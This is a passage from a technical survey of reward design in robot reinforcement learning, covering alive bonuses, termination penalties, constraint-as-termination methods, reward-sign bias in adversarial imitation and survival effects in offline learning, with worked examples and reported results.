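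99 × b/v

steps on average. If v is 1, that is 99 steps for a bonus of 1 and 495 steps for a bonus of 5. At the walker's 60 steps per second, the two thresholds are 1.7 seconds and 8.3 seconds. With the smaller bonus, a beginner that staggers along for two seconds already outscores one that stands. With the larger one, standing beats every attempt that fails within eight seconds, so the algorithm has little reason to pursue the early attempts that could have led to walking. With no bonus, standing earns nothing, and even a forward lunge is an improvement.

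The researchers tried three values on one simple walker with one learning algorithm, and they caution that other algorithms and more realistic robots may behave differently. A bonus of 5 is not always too large. In *HuMBLE*, a robot that ignores a command to walk straight ahead still earns about 35 of a possible 40 per step. By the same formula, walking has to last about 693 steps, or 14 seconds, to be worth the risk. But this stage of training starts with a policy that has already learned to copy human walking, and each episode begins in a recorded pose that suits the commanded speed. Since the policy never has to discover walking from a standstill, the large bonus probably does less harm.

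### Standing still to collect the bonus

The same failure came up in a series of public competitions built on osim-rl, a simulator in which artificial muscles move a human skeleton. *Artificial Intelligence for Prosthetics* (Kidziński, Ong and colleagues, 2019) describes the 2018 challenge, in which the model had to match a changing target velocity. Many of the solutions it presents added their own reward terms. The 2019 challenge, called Walk Around, gave the model a map of target velocities to follow. Its reward consisted of an alive bonus and a reward for footsteps, minus penalties for effort and for missing the target velocity.

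In *Is this reward function good for competition evaluation?*, posted on the project's GitHub page, a user called luckeciano warned that a model could collect nearly all of this reward without leaving its starting position, either by stepping on the spot or by taking one long step and holding it until the episode ended. In one test, a single footstep earned a reward of 47, with only about 10 lost to effort and velocity penalties. The user worried that top entries might not walk at all and proposed changing the weights. The second round of the competition added a bonus for completing the task.

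The way a policy controls the joints can make standing still easier to learn. In some tests in *Learning to Locomote*, the policy chose target joint angles, and a simple controller supplied the torques. The policy could then hold a standing pose and collect the bonus with one constant set of angles, so training got stuck at standing still more often than when the policy chose torques directly. Walker2D was especially prone to this, so the researchers first trained it from a wider range of starting poses and returned to the usual start once it had a basic gait. Today's robots, including Disney's robot and the humanoids in *HuMBLE*, commonly use target angles, so their designers have to discourage standing still in some other way.

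Chen and colleagues recently saw a version of this failure even though they used no alive bonus. On stepping stones and balance beams, a policy trained from scratch tended to stop in front of the obstacle to avoid falling. They report that it never overcame this with the ordinary reward for matching the commanded speed, which is small when the robot moves far too slowly.

Their reward weights help explain why. A robot that stands upright in front of an obstacle, with no command to turn, receives up to 3.1 per step for its posture and heading. A robot that is also moving at the commanded speed receives up to 5.1. If a failed crossing ends the episode at once and a successful one brings the full reward from then on, the robot gains by trying only when it succeeds more than 61% of the time, and a robot early in training succeeds far less often.

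The team added a reward of 1.5 per step whenever the robot's forward speed was between 0.3 and 1.5 times the commanded speed. This raises the reward for moving to 6.6 and lowers the break-even point to 47%. The robot can also slow down for a difficult foothold without losing the extra reward. The finished policy crossed simulated stepping stones in 99.9% of trials. The team's ablation tests removed other parts of the system, so they don't show how much of that success came from the new reward.

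### Manipulation and rewards for finishing

Many manipulation tasks end the episode when the robot succeeds, such as when an arm has put a part in a bin. The simplest reward is 1 for success and 0 for everything else. Engineers call this reward sparse because most steps bring no reward. Discounting rewards faster success. At γ = 0.99, success on step 50 is worth 0.61 and success on step 100 is worth 0.37.

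Suppose the arm can carry the part slowly, which takes 100 steps and never fails, or quickly, which takes 50 steps but ends with the part on the floor 30% of the time. It can also hold the part and never put it down. Dropping the part ends the episode. The expected returns under four reward rules are:

| Reward rule | Carry slowly | Carry quickly | Hold for ever | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
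| 1 for success | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0 | Carry quickly |
| 1 for success, −1 for a drop | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0 | Carry slowly |
| The same, with a cost of 0.01 per step | −0.26 | −0.15 | −1 | Carry quickly |
| The same as the second rule, with a bonus of 0.02 per step | 1.64 | 1.03 | 2 | Hold for ever |

The drop penalty makes the arm careful, but the time penalty then makes rushing worth the risk again. Under the third rule, every choice has a negative return and the arm does best by finishing early, so its training favours ending the episode, provided the arm succeeds.

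In the last row, an alive bonus that would help a walking robot spoils the task. Finishing earns a single reward of 1 but gives up all later bonuses, so any bonus above about 0.01 per step makes holding the part forever the best choice. Other frequent rewards can have the same effect. If the arm is rewarded at every step for keeping the part close to the bin, and success ends the episode, it may earn more by hovering over the bin than by finishing. The engineer can prevent this by making the success reward larger than everything the arm could earn by waiting, or by letting the episode continue after success and rewarding every step the part spends in the bin. With the second remedy, the arm again loses future rewards if the episode ends early.

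Another drawback of sparse rewards is that a robot learns nothing from them until it first succeeds. Chen and colleagues had this problem when teaching their humanoid to switch between walking and vaulting, because one reward came only after the robot crossed the obstacle. They started some episodes on the far side, where the robot received the reward immediately, so the critic could learn that being there was valuable. They also added a smaller reward that grew as the robot approached the target.

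A time penalty can lead a robot to fail on purpose, for the same reason that a walking robot with only energy penalties scores best by falling. In the example above, the drop penalty of 1 prevents this. Without it, an arm that had almost no chance of success would lose less by dropping the part at once than by trying for 100 steps.

The robotics company Physical Intelligence improved π*0.6 (2025) with a reward that penalises both time and failure. π*0.6 is a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The reward is 0 for a final step that completes the task, a large negative number for a final step that fails, and −1 for every other step. If an attempt is sure to succeed, the value of a state is therefore minus the number of steps still needed, and training favours actions that bring success closer.

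The size of the failure penalty determines whether a robot does better by continuing an attempt or by failing on purpose. Suppose the robot loses 1 point per step and C points if it fails, and an attempt needs k more steps and then succeeds with probability s. Without discounting, the robot loses k + (1 − s)C points on average if it continues, and C points if it deliberately fails right away. Continuing is better only if C is greater than k/s. With 500 steps to go and an even chance of success, the penalty has to exceed 1,000. For a beginner that succeeds one time in twenty, with the same number of steps to go, it has to exceed 10,000.

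## Using termination to enforce safety limits

If a robot can fail on purpose, the penalty for failure must exceed some threshold before continuing becomes the better choice. Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) prove in *Safe Value Functions* that such a threshold exists for a broad class of machines and tasks, and show what makes it large. Other researchers have applied the idea to limits a robot can break while still walking, such as a motor's maximum torque. Their methods take away future reward whenever the robot breaks a limit, even though it keeps moving.

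### The viability kernel and the penalty threshold

Once a walking robot leans far enough and is tipping fast enough, no motor command can stop it from falling, even if its torso is still well off the ground. The viability kernel is the set of states from which the robot can avoid failure forever, by choosing actions that keep it within that set. From any state outside the kernel, the robot will eventually fail whatever it does.

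Massiani and colleagues compare two ways of setting a task. The designer can ask for the highest return among policies that never fail, or can allow all policies and subtract a penalty p when the robot fails. The penalty is much easier to build into a learning algorithm. The researchers prove that both versions have the same optimal policies once p is above some finite threshold. Every optimal policy then avoids failure from every state in the viability kernel. Raising p further does not reduce the best return, because a policy that never fails never incurs the penalty.

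The proof compares values on either side of the kernel's boundary. A robot outside the kernel fails within some maximum number of steps T, so the penalty lowers its value by at least γ^T × p. A robot inside the kernel can escape the penalty altogether, so its value has a floor that doesn't depend on p. A large enough penalty therefore makes leaving the kernel worse than staying in it. If leaving could gain the robot at most A in other rewards, the penalty is large enough when

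p > A/γ^T

The threshold grows exponentially with the time to failure, and it grows faster when γ is small, which makes the robot short-sighted.

In the smallest example in the paper, a machine with a discount factor γ of 0.1 starts in a safe state. It can stay there for a reward of 0 per step, or leave for a single reward of 1 and fail one step later. The failure penalty p comes one step after the reward, so it is discounted to a tenth of its size. Leaving is therefore worth 1 − 0.1p, and staying is better only if p is above a threshold of 10. If the failure came three steps after the reward, the threshold would be 1,000. With γ = 0.99, the two thresholds would be 1.01 and 1.03.

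Penalties are a poor tool for a designer who wants to tolerate some risk, such as a 10% chance of leaving. The optimal policy always leaves if the penalty is below 10 and never leaves if it is above 10. At exactly 10, leaving and staying have the same value, so every policy is optimal, including one that always fails.

In another example, a robot is at the ledge of a shelf, five seconds' drive from the safe end. It loses 1 point per second while driving to safety. If it drives off the ledge, it gains 1 point per second while it falls, and then it breaks. Without discounting, the penalty for breaking must exceed 6 to deter a one-second fall, because driving to safety loses 5 points and falling gains 1. With discounting that shrinks rewards to 37% of their value each second, the threshold rises with the length of the fall, from 4.4 for one second to 39 for three seconds and 295 for five. Massiani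 and colleagues therefore advise penalising the earliest state from which failure is certain. For a walking robot, that favours ending the episode at a steep tilt over waiting for the torso to hit the ground.

Ordinary reward terms can also raise the threshold. The researchers simulated a satellite that fails if it crashes or drifts out of radio range, with γ = 0.6. When the only reward was for resting at the target orbit, any penalty above zero was enough. They then gave a reward of 1 per step for being near the target distance at any speed. A satellite passing through too fast to avoid failure could also earn this reward, and the threshold rose to 111. When the reward instead penalized high speed and thruster use, the threshold was 136.

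The theorem is consistent with the earlier Ant example, in which no finite bonus could make trotting better than running at every risk of falling. The theorem assumes that an action always has the same result, whereas running carried a small random chance of a fall on each step. Massiani and colleagues expect the theorem to extend to machines that can stay safe under any random disturbance. If no state is safe in that sense, they expect penalties to harm the policy's performance.

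Neural networks add another difficulty, because lowering the estimate for a doomed state also tends to lower the estimates for similar states inside the kernel. The researchers leave open whether a finite penalty is still enough in that case.

The theorem puts almost no restriction on what counts as failure. A designer can include falls, overheated motors, departures from a mapped area or stops by a human supervisor, and a large enough penalty will make the optimal policy avoid all of them wherever the robot and its surroundings make that possible. If an event comes at a fixed time whatever the robot does, like the deadline in the Hopper experiment, the viability kernel is empty and no policy can avoid the event.

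### Ending the episode when a robot breaks a rule

*Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2021) applies this reasoning to rules in general. An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical model of a task with states, actions and rewards. In the constrained version, each step also has a cost, and the designer sets a limit C on the total. For example, a robot crossing a room might incur a cost of 1 each time it touches a wall, with at most three touches allowed.

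Sun and colleagues convert this into an "early-terminated" task, which has no constraint. The task goes on as normal while the running total of the cost is at or below C. When the total exceeds C, the robot enters an absorbing state with a fixed reward. They prove that if this reward is low enough, the best policy for the early-terminated task is also the best policy for the original task. An ordinary learning algorithm can then find this policy.

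Some termination rules don't change the best policy. A robot that has to run forward as fast as possible does best by staying on its feet, whether or not a fall ends the episode, so ending the episode at a fall only saves training time. A rule that ends the episode when the robot enters lava does change the best policy if the shortest route to the goal runs through the lava.

Early termination can help a lot when many states are forbidden. For tasks with a finite number of states and no randomness, Sun and colleagues compare learners with and without early termination by the most reward each can lose before it finds the best policy. If 900 of 1,000 states are forbidden, early termination can cut that loss by a factor of about 10, because the learner doesn't need to explore the forbidden states.

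The disadvantage is that the robot gets little practice beyond its first mistake. In a simulated maze with lava, a learner that acts at random and restarts whenever it touches the lava sees only a limited part of the map. Sun and colleagues address this with a policy that learns to apply what it knows about one part of the map to another. The lack of experience can be much worse on a real robot with dozens of limits.

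### Constraints as Terminations

Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024), in *CaT*, developed a gentler form of early termination for Solo-12, a light quadruped whose motors should not apply more than 3 newton metres of torque. The method, Constraints as Terminations, turns each violation into a probability of losing all future reward. A small violation gives a small probability. The calculation has four steps:

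1. For each limit, measure how far the robot is over it. A torque of 3.6 newton metres is 0.6 over.
2. Divide this by a running average of the largest recent violations of the same limit, and cap the result at 1. If that average is 1.2, the result is 0.5.
3. Multiply by the maximum probability assigned to that limit. If the maximum is 0.25, the result is 0.125.
4. Repeat this for every limit and keep the largest result. This is the termination probability δ.

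The learner then scales down the reward for that step and for every later step by 1 − δ. The return becomes

G = (1 − δ₁)r₁ + γ(1 − δ₁)(1 − δ₂)r₂ + γ²(1 − δ₁)(1 − δ₂)(1 − δ₃)r₃ + …

On average, this equals the return the learner would get if it tossed a weighted coin at each step and counted no reward from the first losing toss onward. The learner does not need to toss the coin, because it can use the probability directly.

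Suppose the robot earns 1 per step and the discount factor γ is 0.99, so its expected future reward is 100. A single violation with a termination probability of δ = 0.125 reduces that by 12.5. Small violations add up if they continue, and δ = 0.01 on every step lowers the value from 100 to about 50.

The critic's target for each step is now

target = (1 − δ)(r + γV(s′))

When δ = 0, this is the usual bootstrapping target. When δ = 1, the target is zero, which is slightly harsher than an ordinary termination because the robot also loses the reward r for the last step.

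The change to PPO takes a few lines of code. After the simulated robots collect experience, the program computes δ for every step, multiplies each reward by 1 − δ and stores δ in place of the signal that marks the end of an episode. That signal is normally 0 or 1, so the PPO code also has to accept fractions, but the rest of the algorithm stays the same.

The simulator keeps running after a violation instead of resetting, so the robot can learn to bring an overloaded joint back within its limit. The robot can't learn this with plain early termination, because all reward after the violation counts as zero, however well it recovers.

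Constraints as Terminations separates the loss of future reward from the end of the attempt, although the two happen together in an ordinary fall. A simulated Solo-12 can lose part of its future reward many times in a ten-second episode while it keeps walking. Training discourages excess torque and hard impacts without linking the loss to being stopped or returned to the start.

Chane-Sane and colleagues use hard limits for events that should never happen and soft limits for the rest. Body or knee collisions and hard foot impacts are hard limits, with a maximum termination probability of 1. Torque, joint speed, smoothness and walking style are soft limits, for which the maximum rises from 0.05 to 0.25 during training. Early in training, the robot is therefore penalized only lightly for breaking soft limits while it learns to walk. The style limits, such as keeping the body level, apply only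 on flat ground because a robot has to tilt to climb.

The researchers compared four methods on flat ground in simulation and averaged the results over four training runs. One, N-P3O, gives the learning objective a penalty term for each group of limits and needs extra critics to estimate the violations.

| Method | Total reward | Time with any joint over the torque limit |
|---|---|---|
| Constraints as Terminations | 682.9 | 0.5% |
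| N-P3O | 593.2 | 8% |
| The new method with every limit hard | 0 | Not applicable |
| Plain early termination at any violation | 0 | Not applicable |

The zeros probably come from the number of limits, which is more than 60. Suppose an untrained robot had a 95% chance of staying within each limit on any given step, independently of the others. It would stay within all 60 on only about 5% of steps, and would do so on two steps in a row about once in 470 tries. With plain early termination, almost every step would have a value of zero, so the values wouldn't distinguish better actions from worse ones.

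The comparison with N-P3O is less decisive. Chane-Sane and colleagues used their own reproduction of that method, replaced two of the limits with rewards because N-P3O struggled to learn otherwise, and reported violations only for torque. But the gap in torque violations is large, and their method also needs less code.

They then tested rough-terrain policies on the real robot, with 40 attempts at each of four obstacles. The robot climbed stairs from the front in every attempt, a slope in 97.5% of attempts and a platform about as high as its body in 77.5%. It exceeded the torque limit 0.5% of the time. When it approached stairs sideways, it succeeded in only 42.5% of attempts and often would not walk onto them, much as Chen and colleagues' humanoid stopped in front of stepping stones.

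In another version, the designers made following the speed command a limit, with a tolerance of 0.2 metres per second. A robot that stood still in front of the stairs now broke a limit and lost future reward. Its success on the sideways stairs rose to 85%, and its average over all obstacles rose from 79.4% to 90.6%. Torque violations also rose, from 0.5% to 1.7% of the time. The same loss of future reward that had kept the robot within its limits now pushed it to take more risks, because standing still counted as a violation.

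### Positive rewards and the survival bonus in SoloParkour

Scaling down future reward discourages violations only if that reward is positive. For the earlier robot, whose only reward is a penalty for energy use, walking forever gives a return of −20. A violation with δ = 0.5 halves that to −10, which is a higher return, so the best policy would violate the limits.

Chane-Sane and colleagues therefore assume that rewards are never negative. They note that a designer can meet this condition for any reward with a lower bound by adding a constant. That constant is an alive bonus, and the method may not work without it.

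In *SoloParkour*, Chane-Sane, Amigo and colleagues (2024) add such a constant when they train Solo-12 to climb, leap and crawl using a depth camera. Their main reward is the robot's speed in the commanded direction, capped at the commanded speed, so it is negative when the robot slips backwards. They add a survival bonus of 0.5 per step to keep rewards positive, and set any total that is still negative to zero. A robot sliding back at 0.3 metres per second gets 0.2, and one sliding at 0.7 gets zero.

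The bonus also ensures that violations reduce a robot's expected reward when it is making no progress. Without it, a robot stuck in front of a high step would expect almost no future reward, so it could strain its motors with almost no penalty. With the bonus, standing still is worth 50 points at γ = 0.99, and a violation with δ = 0.1 reduces that by 5.

The team first used PPO to train a policy that received exact measurements of the surrounding terrain. They then used recordings of that policy to help train another that received only camera images and readings from the robot's own body. This second stage reused old experience, so the program stored the size of each violation and recomputed δ whenever it used the recording again. The same recorded stumble could therefore have a different termination probability later in training.

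The real robot climbed a 40 cm step, one and a half times its standing height, in 85% of trials. It leapt a 35 cm gap in 70% of trials and crawled under an obstacle 20 cm off the ground in every trial. When the team removed the limits from the second stage, simulated robots got further along the course but broke the limits far more often, and the team judged those policies unsuitable for the real robot.

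In the real tests, the policy stayed within the motors' limits but probably drew more current than the batteries could supply. The team believes this damaged the batteries over the course of the experiments. The simulator didn't model the batteries, so drawing too much current never reduced the robot's reward during training.

### An alive bonus as the price of survival

*Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows exactly what a constant reward does in methods of this kind. It replaces 1 − δ with a continuation probability α, which is 1 when the robot respects every limit and falls towards 0 as the violations grow:

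α = exp(−λ × total violation)

The designer chooses λ, which sets how heavily violations count. Survival here means the learner still counts future reward. As with Solo-12, the simulated body carries on after a violation.

Let J(r) be the expected return when the learner scales the rewards r by these probabilities. If the designer adds a constant k to the reward on every step, the return becomes

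J(r + k) = J(r) + k × E[α₁ + γα₁α₂ + γ²α₁α₂α₃ + …]

where E means the average over everything that might happen. Each product of α's is the probability of surviving up to that step. Multiplying the sum by 1 − γ turns it into a weighted average of these probabilities, because the weights 1 − γ, (1 − γ)γ, (1 − γ)γ² and so on add up to 1.

The weights are the probabilities that a clock stops on the first step, the second step and so on, if it has the 1 − γ chance of stopping per step that discounting implies. The weighted average is therefore the probability P that the robot is still surviving when the clock stops, and

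(1 − γ)J(r + k) = (1 − γ)J(r) + kP

So the constant adds only k times P, the probability of survival. If a policy never breaks a limit, P is 1. If it has a 1% chance of termination on every step, P is about 0.5 at γ = 0.99.

This makes the alive bonus a price. Suppose a designer wants the highest return from policies whose survival probability is at least ρ. A standard way to solve such a problem is to attach a price η to survival and maximise

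(1 − γ)J(r) + η(P − ρ)

By the identity above, this equals (1 − γ)J(r + η) − ηρ. The last term is the same for every policy, so maximising the expression means maximising the return with an alive bonus of η. The designer can either fix the bonus and accept the resulting survival probability, or set a target survival probability and adjust the bonus during training until the policy reaches it.

For example, suppose a careful gait earns 1 per step and never breaks a limit, while a fast gait earns 4 per step with a 2% chance of termination on each step. At γ = 0.99, the fast gait's survival probability is 0.33. Multiplied by 1 − γ, the returns are 1 for the careful gait and 1.32 for the fast one, so the fast gait has the higher return without a bonus. With a bonus of η, the returns become 1 + η and 1.32 + 0.33η, and the careful gait has the higher return once η is above about 0.47.

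The identity also covers ordinary falls, for which α is 1 on every step until the robot falls and 0 on the step when it does. An alive bonus in a standard walking task is then the weight the objective gives to not having fallen by the time limit.

Because the clock usually stops within a few seconds at γ = 0.99, a policy can have a high survival probability even if it is certain to fail later. The researchers give the example of a policy that is safe for m steps and then always fails, which has a survival probability of 1 − γ^m. With γ = 0.99 and m = 500, that is 0.993, although at 50 steps per second the robot always fails after ten seconds. The method also only makes dangerous actions less rewarding and doesn't block them, so the researchers recommend adding or substituting a system that overrides unsafe commands when a limit must always hold.

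### Results on humanoids and safety tests

The researchers trained three simulated humanoids driven by artificial muscles, using a reward of 1 minus muscle effort. The constant 1 is effectively an alive bonus. The limits covered walking speed, the force of the feet on the ground, the strain on joints at the end of their range and the number of muscles active at once. The method performed about as well as Effort Weight Adaptation, an earlier approach that adjusts the effort penalty during training. The gait agreed with human recordings by 75.9% for the 18-muscle model (75.8% with the earlier approach), 70.1% for the 22-muscle model (69.3%) and 62.9% for the 90-muscle model (64.6%).

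Training was also steadier. All three models walked stably within about the first 5 to 10 million of the 100 million training steps. The researchers caution that the measure of human likeness is coarse, and they ran each method only three times per model.

They also tested whether giving survival more weight in the reward would make the 22-muscle model survive more often. They trained some policies on the usual reward and others on survival alone, as if the alive bonus were the only reward. A humanoid that stood still would keep losing future reward, because the limits included a minimum speed. The survival probability was nearly the same, at 0.68 with survival alone and 0.69 with the usual reward. The policies trained on survival alone also used more muscle effort and broke the limits by more on average. In this task, the 1 in the original reward had already produced about as much survival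 as training could achieve.

The method performed worse on some tasks in Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated problems that give each episode a cost budget of 25. Some of the rewards are negative, so the researchers added an alive bonus of 0.1. They built the method into two standard learning algorithms, SAC and MPO. The table shows the reward, with the cost in brackets, for four of the eight tasks after a million steps. CPO is an established method for problems with a cost budget.

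| Task | Survival method with SAC | Survival method with MPO | CPO | MPO without limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, a runner with a speed limit | 2,608 (0.2) | 2,021 (1.6) | 1,163 (18.2) | 8,654 (979) |
| Ant with a speed limit | 2,779 (0.4) | 829 (1.3) | 1,522 (20.0) | 1,136 (254) |
| PointGoal, a navigation task | 25.6 (57.6) | 15.6 (59.6) | 8.2 (32.8) | 28.0 (56.5) |
| CarButton, a navigation task | 0.1 (311) | 15.5 (303) | −0.8 (41.0) | 26.0 (250) |

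The MPO version stayed within the budget in six of the eight tasks, and the SAC version in five. No method learned a satisfactory policy that met the budget in PointGoal or CarButton within a million steps, but in CarButton the survival method exceeded the budget by much more than CPO did.

The researchers attribute the mismatch to the difference between surviving and staying within a budget. Suppose one policy has a 10% chance of a single violation with a cost of 10, and another has a 10% chance of a single violation with a cost of 1,000. With λ = 0.9, either violation reduces the chance of survival almost to zero, so both policies have a survival probability of about 0.9, but their average costs are 1 and 100. Staying within a budget also requires the robot to know how much of it has already been used, while α depends only on the current state and action.

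Changing λ did not solve the problem in CarButton. With a λ of 0.005, the SAC version earned a reward of 11.3 at a cost of 232. With four larger values it earned almost nothing, and with three of them it still exceeded the budget. Results in PointGoal improved with more training. After three million steps, the SAC version earned a reward of 18.1 at an average cost of 23.3, just within the budget.

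## Survival incentives that nobody wrote into the reward

An engineer who adds an alive bonus intends longer episodes to score higher. Two other ways of training robots can create the same incentive by accident. In adversarial imitation learning, a neural network produces the reward by comparing the robot's behaviour with an expert's, and the formula for that reward can favour long episodes or short ones. In offline reinforcement learning, an algorithm learns only from a fixed set of recordings, and it can teach a simulated robot to stay on its feet even when every reward in the recordings is zero.

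### Rewards from a network that recognises an expert

The best-known adversarial method, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), trains two networks against each other. One is the policy. The other, the discriminator, takes in a state and an action and outputs D, an estimate of the probability that they came from the expert's demonstrations and not from the policy. The policy earns more when D is higher, so it learns to move like the expert. Researchers have used several formulas to convert D into a reward, including these three:

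positive form: r = −log(1 − D)

negative form: r = log D

neutral form: r = log D − log(1 − D)

All three rise with D. The positive form is never below zero, the negative form is never above it, and the neutral form changes sign at D = 0.5. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) point out in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* that such methods often implicitly treat everything after a termination as worth zero. By the sign rule, the positive form then acts as an alive bonus and the negative form as a per-step penalty, whatever the expert did.

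Suppose a clumsy walking robot gets D = 0.1 on every step early in training. At γ = 0.99, the returns are:

| Reward form | Reward per step | Falling at once | Staying up for ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.105 | 0.1 | 10.5 |
| Negative | −2.30 | −2.3 | −230 |
| Neutral | −2.20 | −2.2 | −220 |

The discriminator's output is the same in every row, but the robot gets more reward by staying up under the positive form and by falling under the other two.

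Kostrikov and colleagues measured how much of a robot's success this effect can explain. They trained the one-legged Hopper with an untrained discriminator that output 0.5 for every input, so the positive form of the reward was a constant 0.69 per step. Without seeing any demonstrations, the Hopper scored around 1,000, about a third of the expert's score, and beat behavioural cloning, which trains a policy to copy the expert's recorded actions. The benchmark gives 1 point per step for staying upright, and its episodes last at most 1,000 steps, so a Hopper that merely stood for the whole episode would score about the same.

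In a task that ought to end, the positive form does harm. Kostrikov and colleagues give an example with two ordinary states and a goal. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. A learner goes from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again, and only then to the goal. The move from 1 to 2 makes up half of the expert's moves and half of the learner's, so an ideal discriminator gives it D = 0.5. The move to the goal makes up half of the expert's moves but a quarter of the learner's, so D is 2/3. The move back never appears in the demonstrations, so D is 0. With the positive form, these moves pay 0.69, 1.10 and 0, and at γ = 0.99 the returns are

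expert's route: 0.69 + 0.99 × 1.10 = 1.78

route with the detour: 0.69 + 0 + 0.98 × 0.69 + 0.97 × 1.10 = 2.44

The detour scores higher than a perfect imitation of the expert.

Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020) work out when this happens in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*. Suppose an action the expert would take gives a reward of R and any other action gives 0. One step from the goal, finishing gives R and ends the episode. Alternating between a wrong action and a right one gives 0, R, 0, R and so on, for a discounted total of γR/(1 − γ²). This total is more than R whenever γ is above 0.618, and almost 50R at γ = 0.99.

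Kostrikov and colleagues saw the same failure with a simulated Kuka arm that had to reach a block, or push one block against another, as quickly as possible. People wearing virtual-reality headsets recorded the demonstrations. A learner using the positive form failed completely, even with 600 demonstrations.

### Giving the ending a reward of its own

Kostrikov and colleagues fix the problem by letting the discriminator judge endings too. When an episode terminates, their program appends an absorbing state to the recording, which it marks with an extra number that is 1 after a termination and 0 otherwise. It does this for the expert's recordings as well as the learner's. The discriminator then gives the absorbing state its own D, and so its own reward rₐ, and the return from the last step changes from r to

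r + γrₐ/(1 − γ)

Their algorithm uses the neutral form. If the arm's expert finishes quickly and the learner finishes slowly, absorbing states are more common in the expert's recordings than in the learner's. If the discriminator's output D is 0.7 for those states, the reward rₐ is 0.85 per step, and finishing adds 84 points to the return at γ = 0.99.

For a walking robot the correction works the other way, because the learner falls far more often than the expert. If the absorbing state also has D = 0.1, the clumsy robot scores −2.2 − 217.5, or about −220, for falling at once, the same as for staying up for ever. If its walking looks even slightly more like the expert's than the absorbing state does, staying up scores higher. Adding a constant to every reward no longer changes which policy is best, as with the neutral ending reward of 100 for an alive bonus of 1.

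With this change, the Kuka arm quickly learned to imitate the human demonstrations. The critic learned the absorbing state's value by bootstrapping, because calculating it directly from the formula made training much less stable.

The correction uses the same absorbing state for every ending, which causes problems when an episode can end in success or failure. Jena and colleagues tested this in small grid worlds, including one where a learner faces four coloured doors. Opening any door ends the episode, but only the red one counts as success. They compared Discriminator-Actor-Critic with a simpler remedy, which uses the neutral form and leaves the value after an ending at zero. With this remedy, the penalty for a wrong action equals the reward for a right one, so one step from the goal, looping is worth −R/(1 + γ) and finishing is worth R.

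| Task | Positive form | Negative form | Discriminator-Actor-Critic | Neutral form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the goal in an empty room | 3% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fetch a key, unlock a door, reach the goal | 0% | 100% | 83% | 100% |
| Open the red door out of four | 0% | 93% | 26% | 97% |
| Open the red door, then the blue one | 0% | 83% | 70% | 91% |
| Cross a room with lava | 0% | 85% | 76% | 97% |

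The percentages are success rates over 60 test episodes from three training runs. In the first two tasks, an episode can end only in success or at the time limit, so a penalty on every step pushes the learner towards the goal. A learner trained with a constant penalty and no demonstrations solved the empty room every time. With four doors, Discriminator-Actor-Critic succeeded about as often as picking a door at random would, which fits the explanation that the right and wrong doors lead to the same absorbing state. However, Jena and colleagues used their own version of the method with a different learning algorithm, so the low scores are weaker evidence against the original.

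The neutral form has the opposite limitation. It suits tasks with a goal, but early in training it penalizes a clumsy walker at every step, and Kostrikov and colleagues warn that learners then commonly end their episodes early. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (Wang, 2021) confirmed the problem by comparing eight reward formulas on six simulated tasks. On a scale where the expert scores about 1, the neutral and negative forms both scored 0.01 or less on the Ant, Hopper and Walker2D, while the positive form scored between 1.0 and 1.1. On HalfCheetah and the reaching task Reacher, all three scored between 0.88 and 1.11. Episodes in those two tasks always run to the time limit, so the sign of the reward cannot lead the learner to shorten or prolong them.

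One positive formula, e^D, did badly. Its reward lies between 1 and 2.7, and it scored about 0 on the Ant, 0.56 on Hopper and 0.24 on Walker2D. Wang suspects that guaranteeing a reward of at least 1 for unconvincing behaviour spoils early training. The alive bonus of 5 that left Walker2D standing still may have harmed training in a similar way.

### A three-state test

A high score on a walking benchmark can therefore come partly from the sign of the reward rather than from the demonstrations. *DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020), a set of small tasks that each check for a single flaw, includes a test for this. The learner starts in one state and can only move to a second. From there it can go back or move to a third state, which ends the episode. If it never reaches the third state, the episode ends after ten steps. The test has two versions: one gives every state a reward of +1,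 so the best policy is to keep moving between the first two states, and the other gives every state a reward of −1, so the best policy is to reach the third state as soon as possible.

They ran three published implementations of GAIL 15 times each, using demonstrations of the best policy. Two implementations matched the expert in the +1 version and did worse than random in the −1 version. The third succeeded in the −1 version and failed in the +1 version. A researcher who tried only one version of the task would have judged at least one of them perfect.

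A method that learns its reward by comparing pairs of short clips to see which is better had a different problem. The implementation used clips of equal length and ignored how episodes ended, so every clip in this task had the same total reward and the comparisons gave the method nothing to learn from. The learned reward kept its random starting values, and whether the policy prolonged or ended its episodes varied from run to run.

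The sign of the reward still matters in current methods for imitating recorded motion. Disney's robot and the humanoids in *HuMBLE* learn from hand-written measures of how closely they follow a recording, with no discriminator. Their large survival bonuses deliberately reward staying up, which removes an accidental incentive to fall. An adversarial method still has the survival bias if its reward cannot go below zero and a fall counts as zero. If a robot only has to walk, Wang's results give its designer little reason to remove that bias.

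### Hoppers trained on the wrong rewards

In offline reinforcement learning, the algorithm cannot try an action to see what happens. An ordinary learner may overestimate an action that the recordings barely cover, and the finished policy then chooses it with confidence. Many offline algorithms guard against this with pessimism, which *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as subtracting a penalty that grows with the uncertainty of each estimate:

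pessimistic value = estimated reward + estimated value of what follows − penalty

Suppose a learner subtracts a penalty of 1/√n from the average value of an action that appears n times in the recordings. An action with an average value of 0.5 over 100 appearances gets 0.4. An action that appears once, with a value of 1, gets 0. According to *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025), this pessimism encourages a policy to stay within the data. Learners that can experiment often do the reverse and add a bonus for uncertainty, so that they explore.

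Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) report a side effect in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*. One of their datasets contains recordings of a moderately skilled Hopper that stayed up for an average of 457 out of a possible 1,000 steps. They replaced the rewards in this dataset with zeros, random numbers between 0 and 1, or the negatives of the true rewards. They also deleted the step on which each fall happened. The table shows how many steps the trained policies lasted on average.

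| Algorithm | True reward, falls kept | True reward, falls deleted | Zero reward | Random reward | Negated reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATAC | 808 | 840 | 1,000 | 999 | 998 |
| PSPI | 907 | 834 | 898 | 993 | 908 |
| IQL | 571 | 446 | 539 | 595 | 631 |
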